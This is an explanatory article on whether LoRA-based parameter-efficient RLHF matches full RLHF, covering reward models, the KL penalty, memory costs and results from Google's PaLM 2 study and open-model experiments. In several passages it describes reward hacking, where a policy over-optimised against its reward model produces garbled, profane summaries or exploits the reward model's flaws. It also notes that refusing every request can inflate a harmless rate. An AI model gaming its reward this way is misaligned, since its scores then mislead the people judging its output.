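# Whether parameter-efficient RLHF matches full RLHF in summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness

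## What RLHF trains and what LoRA leaves frozen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of text. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate model learns to predict which response they will choose. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the separate model scores highly. RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good response more easily than they can define one, such as summarising text, giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones.

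RLHF needs a lot of hardware, since it keeps several large models in memory at once and trains some of them. Full RLHF updates every weight of the models it trains. Parameter-efficient RLHF (PE-RLHF) leaves the existing weights alone and trains small matrices added beside them, most often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. They tested it on supervised tasks, in which a model imitates given answers, and found it about as good as full fine-tuning or better on four families of models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning is a different problem, because the model has no answers to imitate and must find better ones by trial. At Google, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *PERL*, compared the two kinds of RLHF on the company's PaLM 2 language models. (The second version of their paper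 replaced the name PERL with PE-RLHF.)

### One post through three stages

The usual recipe has three stages and goes back to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Its data came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In one post, reproduced in OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The model has to summarise his post in a sentence or two.

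A pretrained language model has learned to continue text, but it hasn't been trained to stop and summarise. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** gives it the gymnastics post followed by a summary that a person wrote, and adjusts its weights to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that summary more probable. After many thousands of posts, the resulting SFT model can summarise, but it has learned to imitate the summaries it was trained on, including the sloppy ones.

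**Reward model.** Next, people compare summaries. One candidate for the gymnastics post begins "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time"; another is in the first person and misspells "gymnast". Suppose that a labeller prefers the first. The reward model reads the post together with one summary and puts out a single number, and training pushes the number for the preferred summary above the number for the other. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

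−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the post, y_w is the summary the labeller preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and σ of the score difference is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would choose y_w. The logarithm is natural. If the model scores the preferred summary 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.17. Training averages this loss over the whole comparison set, which has 92,000 pairs for the Reddit posts.

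The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change the loss, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0.

**Reinforcement learning.** The third stage uses the post and no human summary. A copy of the SFT model, now called the policy, writes its own summary of the gymnastics post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The policy then writes new summaries with the new weights, and the cycle repeats. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty:

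J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_SFT )

π_θ is the policy with weights θ, and π_SFT is the SFT model from which it started. E is the average over posts x and the summaries y that the policy writes for them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π_SFT. It is the average of log( π_θ(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ), where π(y|x) is the probability a model assigns to summary y given post x. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Sidahmed and colleagues also multiply the reward by (1 − β), but since they set β to 0.05, this is nearly equivalent to using the formula above with β at 0.053.

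The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human preference, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce text that it scores wrongly. OpenAI shows this on the gymnastics post, where a policy trained too hard against the reward model produced a summary that starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later contains profanity aimed at the reader. In an invented example, a sensible summary has a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 10, meaning that the policy gives it about 22,000 times the probability that the SFT model does. With β at 0.05, its net reward is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The garbled summary might have a reward of 2.6, but if the SFT model would almost never have written it and the log-ratio is 40, its net reward is 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6, and training moves the policy away from it. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty also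 stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

### Four models in memory

The third stage requires the most computing resources. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, attribute this to the number of large models that must be in memory at once. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as did most RLHF work of that period, which requires four such models.

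| Model | What it does during reinforcement learning | Full RLHF | RLHF with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Trains all weights | Trains added matrices |
| Value model | Estimates the reward to expect from a half-written response | Trains all weights | Trains added matrices |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Frozen | Frozen |
| Reference model | Supplies the SFT model's probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | Frozen |

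The value model estimates, at each token, what reward to expect. This helps because the reward arrives only once a summary is complete, and having one number for forty tokens makes it hard to tell which of them deserve the credit. PPO uses the estimates to judge whether each token turned out better or worse than the average continuation, and raises or lowers its probability accordingly. It also caps how much the policy gains from any one batch of responses, so that a single lucky batch cannot change the policy too much. Stiennon and colleagues started their value model from the reward model's weights and kept it wholly separate from the policy.

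RLHF can use different algorithms. Sidahmed and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE, an older method that adjusts the policy more directly from the score. The extra models they list for the training loop are the reward model and the reference model, which they call the "anchor".

Studies also differ in where they apply LoRA. The Google group used it for both reward models and policies. Sun and colleagues started with an SFT model and a reward model that other researchers had trained in full, and used LoRA only in the third stage. They also trained the value model's small output layer without LoRA. Both approaches count as PE-RLHF, but a weakness in LoRA reward models could show up only in the Google group's results.

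### The added matrices

A language model is for the most part a stack of large weight matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and puts in its place

W + (α/r) B A

where B and A are two thin matrices and training changes only these. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The inner dimension r is the rank, a whole number that the experimenter picks; it has nothing to do with the reward r(x, y), although both literatures use the letter. The constant α scales the size of the change. Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so that the product BA is zero at the outset. An RLHF policy set up in this way therefore begins as an exact copy of the SFT model.

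Take a matrix of 4096 by 4096, the width that Sun and colleagues worked with in LLaMA 7B, and a rank of 16:

- W has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries.
- B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, and A has 16 × 4096 = 65,536.
- LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, which is 0.78% of 16,777,216.

For a square matrix of width d, the share is 2r/d, which shrinks as models get wider. The same rank gives a share of 0.26% at GPT-3's width of 12,288. The share of a whole model is even smaller, because experimenters often leave some matrices without an adapter (the usual word for a B and A pair). All three studies just mentioned attached adapters only to matrices in the attention layers, which let each token draw on the tokens before it. They left the feed-forward layers frozen, and in a transformer of standard proportions those layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in each block. Sidahmed and colleagues trained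 about 0.09% of a PaLM 2 S model at rank 16. The LLaMA experiment trained 16.7 million numbers in total at rank 8, roughly as many as one full 4096 by 4096 matrix contains.

The saving limits what training can change. The matrix A reduces an input of 4096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4096. Training can therefore change the layer's response along at most 16 independent input directions, whereas full fine-tuning could change it along all 4096. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change, and in some of their GPT-3 experiments a rank of one or two was enough. Whether such a low rank is also enough for RLHF has to be tested, and the result may depend on several settings, including rank.

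### Where the savings fall

Most of the memory used in training holds data for updating the weights. Adam, the most common optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the weights and these averages at three times the memory of the weights alone. Gradients take additional memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, or 128 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion. That is 16 bytes per parameter, and a common breakdown is two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the two averages and a second copy of the weight, all stored at higher precision.

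A frozen weight needs only the first two bytes. If LoRA trained 0.78% of that 8-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights would take 16 gigabytes and everything stored for the adapters would take about one more. Hu and colleagues report a similar drop on GPT-3, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of 175 billion two-byte weights. Measured savings are often smaller because training also stores each layer's intermediate results, which LoRA does not eliminate.

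LoRA does not reduce the computation needed to generate responses. To write a forty-token summary, the policy runs through all its layers forty times, and at every step each token goes through the frozen matrices as well as the small ones. Multiplying by a weight takes the same computation whether or not the weight is being trained. Keeping the adapters separate adds a little arithmetic. Computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result as an ordinary matrix avoids this addition, but generation then takes as much computation as it would without LoRA. Under either method, the reward model and the reference model must also process every response.

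Google's timings fit this account. The first version of the paper by Sidahmed and colleagues reports that training a PaLM 2 S reward model on the Reddit data with LoRA took half the peak memory of full training and ran 1.7 times as fast. Reward-model training involves no generation. In the reinforcement learning loop, LoRA needed 76 to 77% of the memory of full training and ran only 1.13 times as fast, and that timing included sampling the responses, scoring them and computing the KL penalty as well as the update.

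Researchers disagree somewhat about why LoRA speeds up training. Hu and colleagues measured a 25% gain in supervised training of GPT-3 and attributed it to skipping the gradients of frozen weights. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, object that LoRA adds computation in training too, most noticeably on a single processor, and attribute the gains in large installations to reduced communication between devices. On both accounts, LoRA speeds up the weight update, which does little to shorten RLHF because much of the training time is spent generating text.

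The memory saving can still determine who is able to run an experiment. Sun and colleagues ran the PPO stage with LoRA on two A100s, but they could not run the full version because it needed eight, which they did not have. Freezing the backbone can save further memory because the policy without its adapters is the SFT model, so one set of frozen weights can serve as both policy and reference. Some implementations share a backbone across the models in the loop for this reason.

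### Four ways of keeping score

A claim that LoRA matches full RLHF means that the two methods score about equally on some metric. Four metrics recur in the literature, and each depends on human labels or another model's judgement, either of which can be wrong.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out, human-labelled pairs in which a reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. A reward model that does so on 780 of 1,000 pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 78%, while guessing would give 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores does not affect the result, so a preferred summary that scores higher by 0.01 counts as much as one that scores higher by 3.

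Mean reward measures a policy by averaging the reward model's scores for its answers to a set of prompts, so three summaries with rewards of 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0 have a mean reward of 1.2. Training already computes this figure, so it is easy to obtain. It can be used to compare only policies scored by the same reward model, because the zero point is arbitrary. The policy has also been trained to raise that model's scores, so poor output can still receive a high reward, as the garbled gymnastics summary shows.

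For an independent evaluation, researchers ask people or, more cheaply, use a judge model, which is a separate language model prompted to evaluate responses. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the policy's response over a baseline's. For summaries, Sidahmed and colleagues' judge prompt lists coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and tells the judge to answer 1 or 2. Judge models can be biased towards the response shown first, so the experimenter presents each pair in both orders and records a win only if the judge picks the same response both times. Otherwise the pair is a tie. If the judge picks the policy's summary in both orders on 60 of 100 prompts and the baseline's on 25, the other 15 are ties and the policy's win rate is 60%.

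Sun and colleagues measured win rates over 805 instructions against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so their percentages cannot be compared with those from a study that used a different baseline. Researchers still use win rates to compare methods within a single study. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes an alternative to PPO, uses two standard tests, the TL;DR posts and the HH (helpfulness and harmlessness) dialogues, and compares the algorithms by judge-model win rates.

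The harmless rate needs no baseline because the judge reads one prompt and one response and answers yes or no to whether the response is harmful. If it answers no for 184 of 200 responses, the harmless rate is 92%. Google's version of the question covers offensive or discriminatory content, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and careless advice on sensitive matters. The question doesn't cover usefulness, so a policy that refused every request could score close to 100%.

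Researchers have given three answers to whether LoRA performs as well as full RLHF. The first is that it does, producing summaries and dialogue of the same quality while training a fraction of a percent of the weights. The second is that it matches full RLHF only under certain conditions, such as a large enough model and a well-chosen learning rate, and otherwise falls behind. The third is that two policies can tie on reward or win rate and still differ in what they retain from earlier training and in how they behave on prompts outside the test.

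## The 2024 Google study that found comparable quality

Sidahmed and colleagues argue that RLHF works, but that its complexity and the computing power it requires hold back wider use. They use LoRA for both the reward model and the policy, and claim that this performs about as well as full RLHF on a varied set of tasks.

The paper came out in March 2024, and the group revised it heavily later that year. In March the group had trained policies only for summarisation and had measured them largely by reward, so its evidence on helpfulness and harmlessness came from reward models alone. For the revision, it also trained policies to give helpful and harmless responses and had a judge model evaluate the output.

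LoRA was one of several parameter-efficient methods available. Another inserts small extra layers into the model, which slows every response. Prompt tuning trains a handful of artificial tokens placed in front of the input, which leaves less room for the input itself. The group preferred LoRA because it has neither drawback.

In the revised abstract, the group claims to show "for the first time" that PE-RLHF performs comparably to RLHF, but this needs qualifying. In September 2023, Sun and colleagues had already reported that LLaMA 7B, with LoRA training 0.2% of its parameters, did better than a fully trained model from AlpacaFarm, a public project for studying RLHF. They used the fully trained model as other researchers had released it, whereas the Google group trained both versions itself, against the same reward model and on several tasks. The claim to be first is more defensible in this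 narrower sense.

### How the comparison worked

PaLM 2 is a family of language models that Google introduced in 2023. The study used three sizes, labelled XXS, XS and S. Google has not published their parameter counts, so their sizes are hard to compare with those of open models such as LLaMA 7B. S is the largest of the three, but the study used a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge.

At each step of reinforcement learning on the Reddit posts, the policy wrote 128 summaries at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that keeps some randomness in the choice of each token but favours the likelier ones. In its textbook form, the REINFORCE update after one summary is

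Δθ ∝ ( R − b ) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

R is the summary's score after the KL penalty, and b is a reference level, for instance the average score of recent summaries. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction of change in the weights θ that raises the probability of summary y fastest. If b is 1.0, a score of 1.6 raises a summary's probability with a strength of 0.6, and a score of 0.7 lowers it with a strength of 0.3. LoRA applies this update only to the adapters in the attention layers.

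The group chose one reward model for each dataset and trained every policy on that dataset against it, with or without LoRA. It trained the reward models for the Reddit and harmlessness data for 5,000 steps each, with 128 comparisons per step. That is 640,000 comparisons per model, or about seven passes over the Reddit data and fifteen over the smaller harmlessness data. A model can start to memorise examples repeated this often, and the group kept the saved copy of each model with the highest pairwise accuracy on validation data.

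When both policies train against the same reward model, a difference in their scores can't come from a difference in what they were rewarded for. However, the study then can't compare an all-LoRA pipeline with a fully tuned one. In the March version, the Reddit policies trained against a PaLM 2 S reward model that the group had fully tuned, so those scores measure LoRA only in the reinforcement learning stage. The group tested LoRA reward models separately, by their pairwise accuracy.

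For the Reddit reward models, the group searched separately for each method's best learning rate, the size of each step the optimiser takes. LoRA worked best at 1e-4 (0.0001), ten times the best rate for full tuning. For the Reddit policies, the group reports a single rate, 1e-5, which it picked after trying five. If both kinds of policy used that rate, it may have suited one better than the other. Judging by the reward models, LoRA would more likely have been at a disadvantage.

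### What the four text datasets contain

**Reddit TL;DR** is the collection of posts and summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used, with 92,000 human comparisons. It is the closest of the four to a standard test of RLHF, and the reward model, the policy and the judge all handle the same sort of text.

The BOLT dataset contains English SMS and chat conversations, with names removed and phone numbers redacted. The group divided them into 11,932 conversations for training, 1,575 for validation and 500 for testing. In the revised version, it reused the reward model it had trained on Reddit instead of training a new one, so the policy learned to summarise messages using scores based on judgements about forum posts. The Reddit reward model could be less accurate here, because a Reddit post has one author and usually a single problem, while a chat has several participants and may change topic.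 Any such weakness would affect both kinds of policy.

Anthropic published the Anthropic-HH dataset in two halves. For the harmlessness half, which has 42,000 comparisons, crowdworkers tried to draw harmful responses out of a 52-billion-parameter language model and then marked which of two responses was less harmful. The Google study did not use the helpfulness half, which has 44,000 comparisons.

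The group took its helpfulness data from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. Stanford says it holds about 385,000 preferences over answers to questions in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice, and that the preferences are meant to reflect which answer is more helpful. Engineering supplies nearly 63,000 pairs and social science about 3,000. People wrote all the answers, whereas the responses in Anthropic-HH came from a model.

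The SHP preferences come from votes, not from side-by-side comparisons made for the purpose. An answer that has been online longer has had more chances to collect votes, so the dataset counts an answer as preferred only if it has more votes and has not been online longer than the other answer. In one example, a Reddit user asks whether molten iron is still attracted to a magnet. The preferred answer explains that iron loses its magnetism at 768 °C and melts at 1538 °C, so molten iron isn't magnetic. The other answer is a link to an encyclopaedia article.

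In that case the more popular answer is plainly the more helpful one, but votes also reward wit and good stories. The judge for this dataset is prompted to pick which of two answers readers would be more likely to upvote, and is told that people upvote interesting and entertaining answers as well as helpful and relevant ones. The study's helpfulness result therefore measures predicted popularity among Reddit readers. It is uncertain how well this carries over to an assistant that has to follow instructions, which is the kind of helpfulness the unused half of Anthropic's dataset was built around.

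Because the study split helpfulness and harmlessness between datasets and gave each policy one aim, no policy had to be helpful and harmless at once. Developers of chat assistants usually want both, and the two can conflict, since the safest reply to a doubtful request may be useless. The Google results don't show whether LoRA handles that conflict as well as full RLHF.

### The scores

These results are for the largest policies, PaLM 2 S, with the larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. The win rates are against the SFT model, which itself scores 50%, the rate expected between two equal models.

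| Task | Measure | SFT model | Full RLHF | RLHF with LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | Win rate | 50% | 87% | 86.5% | 16 |
| Chat messages (BOLT) | Win rate | 50% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 16 |
| Helpfulness (SHP) | Win rate | 50% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 16 |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-HH) | Harmless rate | 75.5% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1 |

Full RLHF scores higher on two tasks and LoRA on the other two. The widest gap is 2.3 percentage points in LoRA's favour, on chat messages. Both methods improve on the SFT model by much more than they differ from each other. On Reddit posts, they gain about 37 points and differ by half a point. The evidence for comparable quality is weakest on helpfulness, where LoRA gains 11.3 points over the SFT model but trails full RLHF by 1.7.

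LoRA achieves 99% of full RLHF's improvement on Reddit posts, 87% on helpfulness, and more than 100% on the other two tasks. The 13% shortfall on helpfulness might matter to someone who cares mainly about helpful answers, but it reflects a gap of 1.7 points, which could be due to chance, depending on how many questions the judge evaluated.

The judge rated 24.5% of the SFT model's responses as harmful, compared with 3.4% for full RLHF and 1.8% for LoRA. LoRA's rate is nearly half lower than full RLHF's in relative terms, but the absolute difference is only 1.6 percentage points. Refusals count as harmless, so some of the improvement under either method may come from refusing more often.

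LoRA trains very few weights, about one in 1,100 at rank 16. At rank 1, which the group used for the harmlessness policy, it trains about one in 20,000 (0.005%). The group tried four ranks for several of its reward models and reported the best. If it chose rank 1 for harmlessness in the same way, the LoRA score was the best of several attempts and the full RLHF score may have come from only one, which would slightly favour LoRA.

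Two policies can also have similar win rates against a shared baseline while doing well on different prompts. If the judge assessed both policies on the same prompts, win rates of 87% and 86.5% on Reddit posts mean that their wins over the SFT model overlap on at least 73.5% of the posts. On helpfulness, the guaranteed overlap is only 24.3%, so the two policies could be doing well on rather different questions.

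### The earlier scores from March

The first version's results point the same way, but with less independent checking, because the reward model used to train each policy also scored it. On Reddit posts, the highest reward PaLM 2 S reached was 2.27 with full RLHF and 2.18 with LoRA at rank 16. Smaller policies showed wider gaps. For two summaries of one post that score 2.27 and 2.18, the reward model's predicted probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring one is σ(0.09), or about 52%, which is close to chance. It would be wrong to call the difference a 4% shortfall, because a reward has no natural zero.

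For summaries of chat messages, the researchers measured more than the reward, though only with the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS. They used two scoring models that had not been used in training. The first estimates the probability that a human rater would answer yes to all six questions in SEAHORSE, a set of summary ratings: whether the summary is comprehensible, free of repetition, grammatical, faithful to its source and concise, and whether it covers the main ideas. The second estimates whether the messages support the summary, so a low score suggests that the summary contains invented details. The policy trained with full RLHF scored 0.372 for quality and 0.876 for support, while the LoRA policy at rank 8 scored 0.411 and 0.921.

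LoRA scored slightly lower on the reward but slightly higher on measures that neither policy had trained on. Sidahmed and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters may help prevent a policy from overfitting its reward model, that is, from learning the quirks of the score along with the preferences behind it. This would explain the results, but the results don't test it, since the reward figures come from a large policy on Reddit posts and the independent ones from a small policy on chats. A proper test would track both kinds of score for one pair of policies during training.

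### Savings, and a claim that disappeared

In the revised version, the group reports that parameter-efficient training of reward models uses up to 50% less memory and is up to 90% faster. The reinforcement learning loop uses up to 27% less memory and is up to 30% faster. The group also tested two tasks beyond text, evaluating the actions of an agent that operates Android apps and answering questions about images, and its finding of comparable performance includes both.

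Google's research site has an unfinished draft of the abstract for *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with the letter X in place of the number of tasks and a partly different list of authors. In it, Sidahmed, Hutcheson and colleagues (2024) also claim that a single set of parameters, meaning training settings such as the learning rate, achieves results on par with RLHF on every task. If the claim held, it would be very useful to small teams, because searching for good settings means training the model repeatedly, which can cancel out LoRA's savings.

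The claim is missing from the revised abstract, and the settings listed in the appendix don't support it. For reinforcement learning, the group used a learning rate of 1e-5 on Reddit posts, 1e-4 on chat messages and 1e-8 on questions about images, so the largest rate is 10,000 times the smallest. The best settings for the SHP reward models also varied with model size and rank. The study supports the conclusion that LoRA can match full RLHF when its settings are tuned for each task. How far LoRA would fall short with settings borrowed from another task is a separate question, and probably the one most users face.

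### Limits the group acknowledges

Sidahmed and colleagues say that their method matches full tuning on held-out test sets from the same domain as the training data, and they leave broader generalisation to future work. A policy trained on Reddit posts was tested on new Reddit posts, and a policy trained on attempts to provoke harmful responses was tested on more such attempts. The chat messages are a partial exception because the reward model was trained on data from another domain, although the policy was trained on chats. They suggest combining several LoRA adapters in one model to make it more robust across domains.

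Sidahmed and colleagues also discuss reward hacking, the failure that produced the garbled gymnastics summary. Other researchers had found that averaging the weights of several reward models makes hacking harder. Sidahmed and colleagues point out that this would take few computing resources with LoRA, because only the small added matrices would need to be trained and averaged, but they had not tried it. The judge's scores give some protection because no policy was trained against the judge, though a judge and a reward model may well make the same mistakes.

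The group tested only one parameter-efficient method, LoRA. Its results don't carry over to prompt tuning or inserted layers, which restrict what the model can learn in other ways. The group also did not test LoRA with quantisation, which stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save more memory, though it expects the two to work together.

Outsiders can't easily check the figures. The Reddit, Anthropic and Stanford datasets are public, but the group ran reinforcement learning on Google's internal software, and Google did not release PaLM 2's weights. In March 2024 the group could point readers to an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 S on Google's cloud service. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists 21 April 2025 as the retirement date of text-bison, its PaLM 2 text model, and recommends a Gemini model instead. No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison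 on Gemini, so independent tests of the finding have to use models with open weights.

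## Comparisons of LoRA and full RLHF on open models

Testing the Google result on an open model would require training two policies from the same SFT model against the same reward model, one with LoRA and one in full, each at its own best learning rate. A limited search of papers up to October 2026 found no such test on human preference data, only less direct evidence. Two reports from September 2023 used LoRA for RLHF but didn't run full RLHF. In October 2026 a group at Berkeley trained policies both ways, but without a reward model fitted to human preferences. Several other studies used LoRA with a simpler method that involves no reinforcement learning.

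### Hydra-RLHF and its missing baseline

In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) set out to reduce the memory that PPO needs. Their design, Hydra-RLHF, uses one base model with two output layers, one to predict the next token and one to output a reward. It adds two sets of LoRA matrices, one for the policy and one for the value model. With both sets switched off, the base model can supply the reference probabilities for the KL penalty and score finished responses, so PPO needs one copy of the large weights instead of four.

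On LLaMA 7B, ordinary PPO with LoRA used 53.2 gigabytes of memory for the models on each processor, and Hydra used 15.9. Using the freed memory to raise the batch size from one response to four cut the time per response from 18.75 seconds to 6.47. Before that change, the weight update took only 1.52 of the 18.75 seconds, and inference took the rest.

The paper also estimates that full PPO needs 220 gigabytes of memory, compared with 68 for PPO with LoRA. Full PPO did not fit on the group's hardware, so they measured its memory use on a smaller model, OPT 1.3B, and scaled the result up. They did not evaluate responses from any policy trained with full PPO because of its "extreme cost".

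Santacroce and colleagues conclude that PPO with LoRA improves on full fine-tuning (FFT). In their tables, FFT refers to supervised training of all the weights, so the comparison is between a model trained with reinforcement learning and one trained without it. Sidahmed and colleagues also point this out in their account of earlier work.

The results do show how much LoRA-based PPO added to supervised training. GPT-4 compared the responses of the two LLaMA 7B models on four datasets:

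| Data | PPO with LoRA preferred | SFT model preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 44.8% | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Assistant dialogues, including Anthropic-HH | 42.2% | 41.7% | 16.1% |
| Instructions with responses ranked by GPT-4 | 43.4% | 43.6% | 13.0% |
| Questions from StackExchange | 42.0% | 46.4% | 11.6% |

PPO with LoRA clearly helped only on summaries. On StackExchange it did slightly worse than the SFT model, and Santacroce and colleagues report that the policies often learned to repeat their answers. These results are much weaker than Google's, but it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to LoRA. The adapters were large, with a rank of 128 on all linear layers, and the group describes PPO as unstable and prone to exploiting flaws in the reward model. Full PPO might have failed on the same three datasets for the same reasons.

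Using a single set of LoRA matrices for both the policy and the value model seems to be a poor way to save a little more memory. On LLaMA 7B, the average win rate was 46.5% with a shared set, below the SFT model's 48.6%, and 55.5% with separate sets. The group suspects that sharing the matrices made PPO more unstable.

### LoRA against a public AlpacaFarm model

Sun and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They trained their LoRA policy with AlpacaFarm's SFT model, reward model and 20,000 instructions, and compared it with the policy AlpacaFarm had trained with full RLHF. The win rates against text-davinci-003 on the 805 test instructions came from a pool of judge models that included GPT-4.

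| Model | KL penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | None (no reinforcement learning) | 37.0% |
| Full PPO, released by AlpacaFarm | KL, negative values set to zero | 46.7% |
| PPO with LoRA | KL, negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| PPO with LoRA | KL, negative values kept | 46.7% |
| PPO with LoRA | None | 48.2% |
| PPO with LoRA | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |

With the same form of penalty, LoRA scored 47.5% and full PPO 46.7%, a difference of about six instructions out of 805. LoRA's own scores varied by 3.1 points depending on the form of the penalty, about four times its apparent advantage over full training. Changing the list of judges could also shift a score by more than the gap between LoRA and full PPO. AlpacaFarm's leaderboard gave its PPO model 46.6% before an update and 49.25% after it. Sun and colleagues rightly used the older pool of judges for both models,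 but LoRA's lead is too small to show that it is better.

The two models differed in more than the use of LoRA. Sun and colleagues trained each LoRA policy for 100 steps of 256 responses, or 25,600 responses in total. AlpacaFarm trained its full model for 20 larger steps, which Sun and colleagues count as 40 of their own, equivalent to 10,240 responses. The LoRA score is also an average over three training runs, while the full score comes from a single released model.

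The comparison may be fair despite LoRA's extra steps. AlpacaFarm's developers had found that full PPO did best at between 20 and 80 of their steps, and they chose which model to release by its simulated win rate. Sun and colleagues saw LoRA improve until about step 100 and then level off. If both models were near their best, the comparison reasonably reflects what each method can reach. LoRA would then have needed two and a half times as many responses to reach its best, and it does not reduce the compute needed to generate each one. Settling the question would require training both policies with the same code and plotting their win rates at each step. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the hardware for this.

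Later citations have tended to omit this caveat. In their 2026 review, Li and colleagues cite the experiment as finding that RLHF with LoRA "can match or even slightly outperform full fine-tuning". They don't mention that the fully trained model came from another group or that it had trained for fewer steps. Readers could easily mistake the experiment for an independent, matched confirmation of Google's result.

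### Scaling, the KL penalty and factual accuracy

The comparisons among the LoRA runs are more reliable, because Sun and colleagues trained all of those policies themselves. The largest effect came from α, the constant that scales the adapter's contribution. At rank 8, setting α to 64 multiplies the product BA by 8, while α = 1, the default in the LoRA code they used, multiplies it by one eighth. Using the default lowered the win rate by about 6 points. That would put the policy at roughly 41.5%, with less than half the improvement over the SFT model that LoRA achieved with α = 64.

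A small α makes each training step change the layer's behaviour less, much as a low learning rate does. A higher learning rate or more steps might therefore have recovered some of the lost performance. A team that tested only the default setting would have concluded that LoRA falls well short of full RLHF, even though Sun and colleagues found parity with the same model, data and reward model.

Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate, which was 48.2% without it and 47.5% with it. This was unexpected because the penalty is meant to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. Without the penalty, the policy's divergence from the SFT model by step 180 was about six times as large as under the standard penalty, yet its win rate stayed between 47% and 49%. Across all runs, win rates were highest at a moderate divergence of around 0.05 to 0.12 per token and eventually fell as divergence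 increased further.

Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself acts as a restraint, since it leaves most of the weights unchanged. If so, a team using LoRA could drop the reference model too and save the memory it uses. But testing this explanation requires a control that they didn't have the resources to run, full RLHF without the penalty. If full RLHF also did well over 100 steps without the penalty, the short training run or the reward model would explain the result, rather than LoRA.

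Each model also wrote short biographies of 183 people as a test of whether PPO had made the models less truthful. An automatic method called FActScore split each biography into single claims and estimated the share that were correct.

| Model | Correct claims | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full PPO, released by AlpacaFarm | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
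| PPO with LoRA and KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

Full PPO lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and LoRA by only 0.3. But the fully trained model also wrote much longer biographies, which are usually less accurate because the model runs out of facts it has learned. The LoRA policy without a KL penalty wrote biographies only 12% shorter than the fully trained model's, and its accuracy was still 3.9 points higher, so length probably explains part of the gap but not most of it.

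A method that keeps the win rate and loses less accuracy would be valuable. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which measured what OpenLLaMA-3B forgot during RLHF, found that many techniques meant to limit forgetting often conflicted with learning people's preferences. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise. LoRA's apparent advantage on biographies rests on a comparison with one model trained with full RLHF, which AlpacaFarm had selected for its win rate, not its accuracy. Another full run, stopped at a different point, might have kept more of its accuracy.

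### A comparison with both policies, but no learned reward

By 2026, many researchers were using LoRA for preference training without asking whether full training would do better. For example, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of how language models simulate the values of different countries, used LoRA at rank 32 to train policies against a reward model, on preferences labelled by people and by GPT. In such studies, a full RLHF run would use more compute without helping to answer the research question.

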